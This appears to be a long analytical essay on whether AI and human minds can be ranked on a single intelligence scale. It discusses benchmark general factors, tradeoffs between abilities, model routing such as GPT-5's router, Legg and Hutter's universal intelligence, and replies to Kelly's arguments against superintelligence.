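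Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, Kearns found that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies seldom publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu instead used release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Newer models tend to be trained with more computation, but also with better data and methods, and release date can't separate the effects of these changes.

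The common factor remains after removing the trend over time. When Krakauer removed it, the largest component fell from 90% of the variation to 77%, and all ten correlations among the five benchmarks stayed positive. A model that was better than expected for its date on one test was usually better than expected on the others. Zhu found a drop from 74.5% to 59.6% in a related measure, but the uncertainty is so large that the true drop could be zero.

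Similar training data could explain some of the remaining correlation between benchmark scores. Most language models are trained on overlapping collections of internet text, so they may learn the same things in the same proportions. Krakauer also points out that developers know the benchmarks and train their models to do well on them, which has no equivalent in the data on human intelligence. A company that works on every popular benchmark will produce models whose scores rise together, even if each gain required separate work.

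A general factor in AI need not be the same as human g. People belong to one species and have similar brains, while models are a series of products, each built to improve on the last. Nobody has traced human g to a single resource, but researchers can measure the size and date of many AI models and see how much of the factor these explain. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement.

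### Training emphasis or inherent conflict

Epoch AI's post contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to develop each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The post treats Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and that alone did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

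If tradeoffs between abilities are contingent, a model's strengths and weaknesses come from how its developer spends its budget. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu, 2026) presents a mathematical theory of this kind, in which training distributes a finite amount of updating among abilities. Favoring one ability leaves less for the others unless they share structure. The theory predicts that developers can improve a neglected ability by training for it explicitly, but it doesn't imply any deeper conflict between abilities.

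After removing the general factor from scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets some of these as real tradeoffs in how the models work. But his general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it would by itself produce an average correlation of about −0.25, just as removing a general factor from people's test scores makes the residuals correlate negatively. The most negative correlation, −0.80, was between school arithmetic problems and graduate-level science questions. When he removed only the time trend, the same pair correlated at +0.47. Models that were unusually good at one for their release date tended to be good at the other, which is hard to reconcile with a tradeoff between them.

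The Claude models in Epoch AI's analysis were weak on the hardest mathematics, including FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. According to Vellum, the later Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on Tier 4 in 2026, compared with Astra's 97.6%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In OpenAI's launch table, Fable 5.1 also scored 67.2 on the coding index, close to Astra's 67.0, and 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, the highest of the models compared. So Claude became good at advanced mathematics while remaining competitive in coding.

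Anthropic may have spent far more on Fable 5.1 than on the earlier models, so comparing them doesn't rule out a tradeoff at a fixed budget. A developer could measure such a tradeoff by training several models of the same size on the same amount of text, with different shares of mathematics and code, and then repeating the experiment with larger models. If the larger models lost less in one subject for each gain in the other, the cause would be the budget.

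## When more resources remove a tradeoff

More resources remove some tradeoffs but not others, depending on the cause. Two abilities may need the same memory or time. A mind may lack the facts it needs to do well at both. Two demands may require different answers when only one can be given. In animals, a tradeoff may also come from an accident of how their bodies evolved.

| Cause of the conflict | Cases | Extra computation or memory | Extra data or better sensors |
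|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities compete for capacity or time | Thinking time in language models; one network trained on many tasks | Moves the frontier outward, and removes the tradeoff if each task needs only a finite amount | Helps if the model has room to learn from it |
| Evidence is missing | Judging moving dots; choosing between slot machines; made-up facts | Little or nothing, once the mind uses its evidence well | Moves the frontier outward or removes the tradeoff |
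| No single output can meet both demands | One fixed level of caution for tests with different penalties; one metaphor that should be both familiar and surprising | Nothing | Nothing, unless it reveals which demand applies |
| Accidents of biology | Skills that appear after brain damage; perhaps the taxi drivers' weaker memory for new drawings | Little for a brain that can't grow, but a machine need not share the accident | Nothing |

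Suppose two jobs each need 50 units of memory. A mind with 80 units can't do both fully, but a mind with 100 can, so the tradeoff disappears. Interference in multilingual translation, where learning one language hurts performance on another, disappeared in much this way as the models grew. If a job can always use more resources, as chess can use a deeper search, adding resources improves both jobs, but the mind still has to divide its resources between them.

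Adding machines can shorten a calculation only when parts of the work can run at the same time. If a calculation takes 100 seconds on one machine and 20 of them go to steps that each depend on the one before, adding more machines can't bring it below 20 seconds.

When a tradeoff comes from missing evidence, getting more evidence eases it. In the drift-diffusion model, combining four equally good sensors with independent noise would halve the noise, so the observer would need only a quarter of the time for the same error rate. The extra sensors wouldn't help if the noise were in the display itself, because all four would pick up the same noise. A slot-machine player gains even more from extra information. With payoff rates of 50% and 60%, the Lai–Robbins term for 10,000 plays is about 45 coins. A player who could see what both machines would have paid on every turn, and always chose the one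 with the higher total so far, would lose about 2.5 coins in total, however long the game lasted.

More resources don't remove conflicts between demands on a single output. No amount of knowledge would let a model name a metaphor for time that is both the most common and the rarest. The model can instead give two metaphors or prompt the user to choose which kind they want.

### Why people aren't smarter already

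The accidents of biology matter most to a 2011 argument by Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig about drugs that promise better memory or concentration. They asked why people hadn't already evolved more of these abilities if more were simply better. Their answer is that evolution balances competing needs. A wider pelvis, for example, would make childbirth safer but walking on two legs less efficient. They distinguish tradeoffs within a task from tradeoffs between abilities.

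Within a task, performance often peaks at a middle level of focus. Someone who gives up on each approach too soon gets little from any of them, and someone who never gives up misses better ones. Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with a formula in which a person attends to one goal for t seconds, gains 1 − e^(−0.6t) from it, and then needs 5 seconds to switch to the next:

Gain per second = (1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

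Focusing for 1 second on each goal yields 0.075 per second, focusing for 2.9 seconds yields 0.104, and focusing for 10 seconds yields 0.067. A drug that lengthened focus would help a distractible person and harm someone already at the 2.9-second peak. Hills and Hertwig cite a study in which modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped low performers on a word-association task and made high performers worse. These results fit a peak in focus but don't prove that focus caused them, because a drug changes many things in the brain at once.

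This model treats the length of focus as a setting and the speed of switching as an ability. A mind that switched faster could exceed the peak. If switching took 1 second instead of 5, the gain would be higher at every length of focus. The best length would fall to about 1.5 seconds, and the highest gain would rise to 0.237 per second.

Hills and Hertwig warn that gains in one ability can have side effects on others. High doses of caffeine can make people anxious and clumsy with their hands. People with a large working memory often fail to notice their own name in speech they are supposed to ignore, although that could also count as doing the task well.

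They also expect such losses to be larger than the gains. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of some resource, and each scores the square root of its units. An even split gives each a score of 7.1. Moving 20 units from the first ability to the second lowers the first score by 1.6 and raises the second by 1.3. If evolution has already found the best split, any shift will lower one ability by more than it raises the other.

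With 200 units, however, an even split would give each ability a score of 10, higher than either ability scores when 100 units are split evenly or 70–30. The argument therefore applies strongly to a drug that redistributes a brain's existing resources, but much less to a machine with more resources. Hills and Hertwig concede that a general "supermind" is possible, but think it is extremely unlikely given evolutionary theory. They don't claim that the human mind is optimal or can't be improved.

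### Constraints that no longer apply

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) start from nearly the same question, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes to enhance people should be able to explain why evolution hasn't already made that change. They think good explanations exist and sort them into three groups.

Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, a heavy burden when food was scarce. Most people in rich countries could now easily eat a little more to fuel a brain that used more energy. Caesarean sections have relaxed the limit that the birth canal placed on the size of a baby's head. Reading and mathematics are also far more useful now than they were to hunter-gatherers.

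Another explanation is that evolution favors whatever leaves the most descendants, which isn't always what people want. Greater mathematical ability could be worth having even if it didn't help people survive or reproduce.

The remaining group covers things that evolution couldn't do or hasn't had time to do. Cells can't make high-performance silicon chips, however useful chips in the brain might be. Evolution can get stuck where every small change reduces fitness. It is also slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a recessive mutation raising fitness by 0.1% would take about 230,000 years to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

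Not all of these explanations involve removing a tradeoff. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that a better capacity for abstract symbols might be worthwhile even if it left less cortex for smell or for navigating by landmarks. That would move a person along the frontier to a point that suits modern life better. More food or safer births would move the frontier itself, and so could a material that biology can't produce.

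Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious about particular enhancements. Sleep does more than save energy, so a drug that replaced it might have drawbacks that extra food couldn't make up for. A bigger brain might not help much, because they put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.33, so one accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. They argue that evolution leaves room for improvement, and that finding out how much takes experiments.

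*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an archived essay replying to Kelly and Hoel, applies similar reasoning to artificial minds. It argues that a brain uses much of its capacity on problems an artificial mind could avoid. Nerve cells are noisy, so brains need a lot of redundancy. Smaller, more tightly packed cells would communicate faster, but human cortical cells are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. People also need skills for getting along in a group, and they have to share what they know through slow and vague language. A machine without these constraints could use the freed capacity for reasoning.

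The essay doesn't estimate how large the savings are, and it acknowledges that brains were still more efficient than supercomputers at many basic tasks. A machine that has to beat people at everything they do can also drop fewer things. It would still need social skills, for example, though not digestion. A reader's comment under the essay adds that better algorithms have limits too. Nobody can learn more than a certain amount from a fixed set of noisy data, which is a problem of missing evidence.

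### Switching between modes

The essay also suggests that a mind with several ways of working might make many tradeoffs temporary by switching between them. People can choose between mental strategies, but only clumsily. If good memory for detail interfered with creativity, a person couldn't turn it off for an afternoon. An artificial system might be able to switch its modules on and off for each task.

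Mind A scored 9 in mathematics and 3 in conversation, and mind B scored 5 and 6. A system that stored both minds and always used the better one for the task would score 9 and 6, so it would dominate each of them.

A *mixture-of-experts* model does something similar within one network. Some of its layers contain several blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small gate scores the experts and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. Training adjusts the gate and the experts together, so an expert may specialize in something that people wouldn't recognize as a distinct task.

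The system matches its specialists only if choosing between them doesn't hurt its performance. For people, choosing does hurt performance. *Control and Interference in Task Switching* (Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2010) traces the research back to 1927, when Jersild had people add 6 to every number on a list, subtract 3 from every number, or alternate between the two. Later experiments with many different pairs of tasks found that alternating takes longer. People are slower when they switch, even if they decide for themselves when to do so.

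Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, tested whether preparation removes the slowdown from switching tasks. Participants saw a letter and a digit together and had to classify either the digit as odd or even, or the letter as a vowel or consonant. The task changed on every second trial, so participants could predict each switch. The slowdown shrank as the pause before each trial grew to 0.6 seconds, but a large slowdown remained even after 1.2 seconds. It affected only the first trial of the new task.

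Psychologists disagree about why some switching cost remains even when people have time to prepare. *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?* gives the usual interpretation, that people can't prepare completely until they see the new problem. Another possibility is that they can but often don't. Kiesel and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this, in which the cost shrank a great deal, and sometimes vanished, when the signal for the next task disappeared after as little as 64 milliseconds. Another team also used brief signals but still found a substantial cost.

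Keeping several tasks ready also slows people down. In a series that mixes tasks, they are slower even on trials that repeat the previous task than when they do only one task throughout. LaPlume et al. (2022) report that this slowing, called the *mixing cost*, tends to be larger than the slowing caused by switching tasks.

In one set of conditions in *Practice and Preparation Time Facilitate System-Switching in Perceptual Categorization*, switching added an average of 168 milliseconds to response time. That delay would add 17% to a one-second decision but only about 0.03% to a ten-minute task. Switching therefore recovers most of a specialist's advantage when tasks are long, and less when they are short and change constantly.

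The same arithmetic applies to software that has to pick a tool at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares two kinds of *routers*, which are programs that choose which model or tool handles a request. A small specialized router takes about 30 milliseconds per choice, and a language model takes about 500. Over 20 steps, choosing would take 0.6 seconds with the small router and 10 seconds with the language model. The guide's design uses the small router by default and consults the language model only when the small router's confidence is low. If that happened on a fifth of the steps, the total would be 2.6 seconds.

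### GPT-5's router

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a router in ChatGPT that chose which GPT-5 model would answer hundreds of millions of people. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, the router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. It based its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals such as how often users switched models by hand and whether the answers were correct.

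GPT-5's router failed almost immediately. On 8 August, OpenAI announced that the switching system had been broken for much of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (Willison, 2025). The models themselves hadn't changed. OpenAI promised to adjust when the router called the reasoning model and to show users which model was answering. Within a week, it had added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings so that users could bypass the router (iAfrica).

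Part of the backlash came from customers who missed their favorite older models and resented losing control over which one they used (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). These complaints had little to do with the quality of the router's choices.

The router increased how often people used reasoning. The Decoder reports that the share of users who did so rose from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the Plus plan. These figures don't measure how often the router chose well, since they would also rise if it sent easy questions to the slow model. OpenAI later withdrew the router from free users and those on its cheapest plan, saying they preferred the ordinary chat experience, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people expect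 faster to mean better, although with AI the opposite is often true.

OpenAI had planned from the start to merge the fast and slow models into one. Robert Nishihara of the software company Anyscale told Goldman that separate models have an advantage, because a developer can upgrade one without disturbing the rest. He also said it is hard to build one model that is best at everything.

### Misjudged tasks and simultaneous demands

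A router that chooses badly can lose much of the benefit of its specialists. If the system that combines A and B picked the right mind 90% of the time, it would average 8.6 in mathematics and 5.7 in conversation, so it would no longer match A at mathematics or B at conversation. If the two kinds of question were equally common and counted equally, it would still have a higher overall average than either A or B, and it would stay ahead of A as long as it chose correctly more than 57% of the time.

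Some misjudgments are hard to avoid because a question's difficulty may become clear only after someone has worked on it. "Is 91 a prime number?" looks easy, and a fast model might answer yes, but 91 is 7 times 13. Consulting a slower model when the router's confidence is low doesn't help when the router is confident and wrong. Running both models on every question and comparing the answers could catch some of these errors, but the system would then lose the reduction in computation that routing was meant to provide.

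Switching also requires tasks to come one after another. *Multitasking* distinguishes this from *dual-tasking*, in which the tasks overlap in time. Running a second copy of a model solves the problem of overlap if each task has its own output, but not if one reply has to meet two demands. A doctor's message to a frightened patient should be both medically exact and kind, and if one specialist handled the facts and another the kindness, the message could contradict itself.

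Something like this may have happened with GPT-5. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and that their answers conflicted in subtle ways when combined, though he couldn't confirm it.

A developer could train a separate specialist for each combination of demands, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten abilities make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. For requests that mix abilities, a single model trained on all ten may take fewer resources than many specialists, even if it is slightly worse than the best specialist at each ability alone.

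## Which minds can be ranked

In the earlier example with mathematics and conversation, mind C ranked below A and B whatever the weights, because both dominated it. How many real pairs can be ranked this way depends on how many abilities count, how strongly they rise together, and how far apart the two minds are. A critic can accept that more resources ease many tradeoffs and still hold that minds have too many separate abilities to be ranked.

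### How often one mind dominates another

Suppose minds have ten abilities, and strength in one is unrelated to strength in the others. If we compare two random minds, each is equally likely to be stronger in any given ability. The chance that a particular one is stronger in all ten is 1 in 1,024, so the chance that either one is stronger in all ten is about 0.2%. With only two abilities, that chance would be 50%.

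One mind may also have a general advantage that raises all its abilities equally. The table gives this advantage in standard deviations of the difference between the two minds on one ability. For example, if each mind's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points around its general level, the difference has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so an advantage of 2 is about 28 points.

| General advantage | Chance of leading on one ability | Chance of leading on all 10 | Chance of leading on all 100 |
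|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 84% | 18% | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 79% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 87% |

A mind with an advantage of 1 leads on more than eight abilities out of ten on average, yet it usually fails to dominate.

Real abilities are correlated. If ten tests all correlate at 0.5 with each other, roughly as human tests do, one person outscores the other on all ten in about 18% of random pairs. At 0.73, the average correlation Ilić and Gignac found between tests of language models, the share is about 38%.

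Tradeoffs make dominance rarer, but mostly between near equals. Suppose that whatever one mind gains on one ability, relative to its rival, it loses on another. Between equals, this cuts the chance that either mind dominates from 50% to zero. For a mind with a general advantage of 1, the chance of dominating falls only from 71% to 68%, and for a mind with an advantage of 2, from 95.5% to 95.4%. This fits the pattern among AI models. Rivals released at about the same time outscore each other on different tests, but models released years apart rarely do.

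The calculation assumes that the advantage applies to every ability. A machine with an advantage of 3 on nine abilities and none on the tenth would dominate only 49% of the time. With a deficit of 3 on the tenth, it would dominate about one time in 750. Kelly's forecast that no one entity will do everything better than people depends on some such gap always remaining.

### Universal intelligence

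Dominance gets rarer as the list of abilities grows, but a weighted sum still gives every mind a number. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to include every ability in *Universal Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The best guess is one head if the coins are fair, but another guess may be better if they are biased, and an agent that learns from past tosses can find it.

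Their formula adds up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Universal intelligence = the sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a K of 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one with a K of 20. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so earning 0.001 more in the simpler environment more than makes up for earning 0 instead of 1 in the more complex one.

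Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

The formula puts some simple agents in a sensible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, a single and fairly complex environment. An agent that records which actions have led to rewards after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. But it can't discover that a game gives rewards only for alternating between two buttons, so an agent that remembers one step further back ranks above it. An agent that also plans two moves ahead ranks higher still, because it will climb a playground slide for no reward when sliding down earns 16 times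 the reward of resting at the bottom. The highest-ranked agent is *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

Legg and Hutter couldn't place people in this order. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain specializes in processing information from the human senses. Legg and Hutter thought some machine learning programs might score higher than people. For more complex agents, they found it difficult to prove which of two has the higher score. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the scores exactly.

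*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still cites the measure as a formal account of intelligence, but defines artificial superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. That definition is close to dominance and doesn't require calculating a score.

### Why dominance fails across all environments

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, so the weights given to environments still matter when ranking agents. They describe an agent by its *policy*, a rule that determines its next action after any possible history. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it. Over all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing.

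Legg and Hutter described a game in which a less intelligent player can do better than a more intelligent one. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. An intelligent player soon answers yes every time. In the 13th round, however, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by saying no.

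Leike and Hutter's proof builds an environment of this kind for any pair of policies:

1. Suppose a clever policy dominates a dull one. At some point that both can reach, they must choose different actions, or they would earn the same rewards everywhere.
2. Construct an environment that produces exactly the observations and rewards leading up to that point, and then checks the next action. If it is the dull policy's action, the environment pays the maximum reward forever. Otherwise it pays nothing forever.
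3. The two policies earn the same rewards up to that point, and the dull one earns more afterwards.
4. The clever policy therefore does worse in at least one environment, so it doesn't dominate.

A computer can simulate this environment because a program only has to store a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call environments like this "buddy environments" because they favor one policy over others. They are also simple, so leaving out very complicated environments wouldn't exclude them.

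Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that an agent of the same kind as AIXI is Pareto optimal, and called this a necessary condition for an optimal agent. The later theorem shows that every agent meets this condition.

This result differs from the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all problems with equal weights. Leike and Hutter's theorem uses no weights and allows one policy to be better nearly everywhere. It implies Kelly's second step, that no mind is best at everything, without relying on tradeoffs or limited resources. But it doesn't single out superintelligence, since by the same standard a person doesn't surpass a thermostat.

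### How the weights decide the ranking

If dominance does not rank any minds across all environments, any ranking across them must come from the weights. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when comparing very long programs, but a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

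Leike and Hutter show that some choices of weights give any version of AIXI a score near zero. If 99.9% of the weight goes to a single environment, in which that version's first action leads to no reward forever and every other first action leads to the maximum reward forever, it scores at most 0.001. Any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With other weights, doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score.

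They consider the languages behind such weights unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to accept only languages that a short program can translate into an ordinary language and back. Leike and Hutter reply that someone must still choose the ordinary language. In their construction, the length of one of the translators also depends on the length of the favored policy's description, which is short for "do nothing".

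Other critics reject the reasons for the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up weighted results assumes that all environments can be compared, which critics of the single scale deny. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a rule about which explanation to believe, and it doesn't imply that success in a simple world matters more than success in a complex one.

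Universal intelligence orders all minds on one scale, but so do countless other weightings, and some of them reverse its rankings. It therefore doesn't refute Kelly's third step, that nobody can order minds on one scale.

### Limiting the list to what people do

Buddy environments reward an arbitrary action, and nobody hires, teaches or competes with others in them. If the list contains only tasks that people do, one mind can dominate another. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and machines, uses a standard of this kind, calling an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain.

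Beating the best person at every ability is much harder than beating an average person at every ability. If an ability followed a bell curve, the best of 8 billion people would be more than six standard deviations above the average. A machine could be better than a given person at everything that person does and still lose to a different specialist in each field.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the idea of a human level because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed resource budget for the comparison. This is a serious problem for any claim that a machine is roughly equal to people. It matters less for a machine that is better than people at every task on every reasonable list, since the choice of list then makes no difference.

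A looser standard is to be better at most tasks, but that can produce circles. Suppose three systems have these scores:

| System | Coding | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If system X beats Y at two tasks out of three, Y beats Z at two, and Z beats X at two, then ranking them by who wins more tasks goes in a circle. Stricter standards make such circles harder to form. On any one task, at least one system in the circle must fail to beat the next, because scores can't keep falling all the way around. If each system has to beat the next at 90% of tasks, it can fail on at most 10% of them, so a circle needs at least ten systems. "Better at virtually all tasks" is therefore a fairly safe way to rank a small number of minds, even though it falls short of dominance.

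### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone can weight all goals and environments without being arbitrary. They also distinguish *familiar intelligence*, which resembles typical human thinking, from *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns rare among people. They take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's suggestion that AI may surpass people in many ways without ever having resembled a normal human.

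An image-recognition program can label photographs reliably and then fail on one with changes too small for a person to see. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an AI system's high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities, because the test samples a narrow set of skills.

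This position includes Kelly's third step but doesn't depend on his first. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) goes further and denies that even a list of numbers could capture intelligence in general, although he thinks people can measure particular aspects of it, such as skill at achieving goals.

Kelly's fourth step, that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, doesn't follow from this view. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This ranking holds because plausible choices of weights give the same order.

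### Surpassing people one ability at a time

In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton CITP, the computer scientist Edward Felten disputes the fourth step. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major league center fielder is far better at the position than Felten because each of them beats him at every skill. He concludes that one mind can likewise be more intelligent than another, however many dimensions intelligence has. He adds that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true.

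A reader's comment under the essay objects that everyone knows the skills a center fielder needs, but nobody knows the components of intelligence as well. This objection matters much less when one mind is ahead on every candidate component, because the ranking then doesn't depend on which components are counted.

Felten expects machines to surpass people gradually, in more and more dimensions, with no single date on which they become smarter. A forum post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, argues that this makes the usual line from mouse to Einstein misleading. It gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write computer code and speak dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A reader answered that OpenAI's o3 got the number right. The post's author replied that particular failures will disappear, but that a single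 scale doesn't work because neighboring abilities contrast so sharply.

Another reader expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, so a single line would describe the trend well enough. In the model with independent abilities, a machine goes from leading people on 2% of abilities to leading on 98% as its general advantage rises from −2 to 2. If that rise took five years, the line would be misleading during those years but would work well before and after them. The disagreement is partly about how long machines will be better than people at some abilities and worse at others.

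### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky drew the long line that places the village idiot close to Einstein, but he doesn't believe that intelligence is a single quantity. He and Nate Soares grant this point to critics in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superintelligence. They reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between humans, who have reached the moon, and chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between AI and people, even if AI had limitations of its own.

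They grant Kelly's third step and deny his fourth, but in their example humans don't beat chimpanzees at every ability. A reader of the post about graphs suggests that a chimpanzee would beat most people at judging a path through the trees, and the chimpanzee Ayumu was faster than untrained people with two-digit numerals. The gap between the species is clear because the abilities on which humans lead, such as language and planning, have large consequences. Their claim therefore depends on judging that some abilities matter far more than others, at least when the question is which species can shape the world.

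*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, shows that a judgment about power can favor a narrow mind. It imagines three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), and assumes that a mind's power is their product. Three designs take equal effort to build:

| Abilities | Power (product) | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 | 5 |

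No design dominates another, but the specialist is the most powerful. The numbers are invented, and ranking minds by their weakest ability would put the generalist first. But if people fear power, a tradeoff between abilities is no reassurance, because a mind can be dangerous without being better at everything.

### One ability that improves itself

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examines the argument that a machine more intelligent than people could design a still more intelligent one, and so on. At first he assumes a measure of intelligence, and calls a machine superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. This definition requires meaningful distances between minds as well as a ranking. Chalmers notes that for almost any measure on which the argument works, there is a rescaled version on which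 the argument fails.

He then restates the argument without intelligence. It requires three things:

- There is an ability G, such as programming, and increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G.
- People can create systems with more G than they have.
- Some other ability H that people care about, such as a kind of reasoning, rises with G.

If all three hold and nothing interferes, G grows from one generation of machines to the next, and H grows with it. If each generation has 10% more G than the one before, G grows about 117-fold over 50 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers acknowledges that diminishing returns of this kind could stop the process.

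Chalmers's argument avoids Kelly's fourth step because it only requires claims like "better than humans at programming" to be meaningful. They clearly are, even if "smarter than humans" is not.

Kelly's first step could still weaken Chalmers's argument, since G might grow at the expense of H. Chalmers has two replies. The abilities have to rise together only in one type of system that people or machines could build. G also only has to make a system better at creating other systems that have H, as a programmer who knows no medicine might help to build a good diagnostic program. But he warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, and that the ability to calculate may rise with G more readily than wisdom does.

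### Where tradeoffs would matter

The four positions differ in how much they concede to Kelly and in how a tradeoff between abilities would affect them.

| Position | "Nobody can order minds on one scale" | "'Smarter than humans' has no meaning" | Effect of a tradeoff between abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Accept | Doesn't follow from their view | None, because their case rests on the variety of goals |
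| Felten | Leaves open | Denies | Could keep a machine from leading on every ability |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Accept | Deny | Could leave a machine with weaknesses, which they allow |
| Chalmers | Grants for the sake of argument | Avoids the phrase | Could stop other abilities from rising with G |

A tradeoff between legal and medical ability would block Felten's route only if improving a machine at medicine pushed it below the human level in law, at every budget its builders could afford. To block Chalmers's route, gains in programming would have to make machines worse at the other abilities people care about, and no better at building separate machines that have those abilities.
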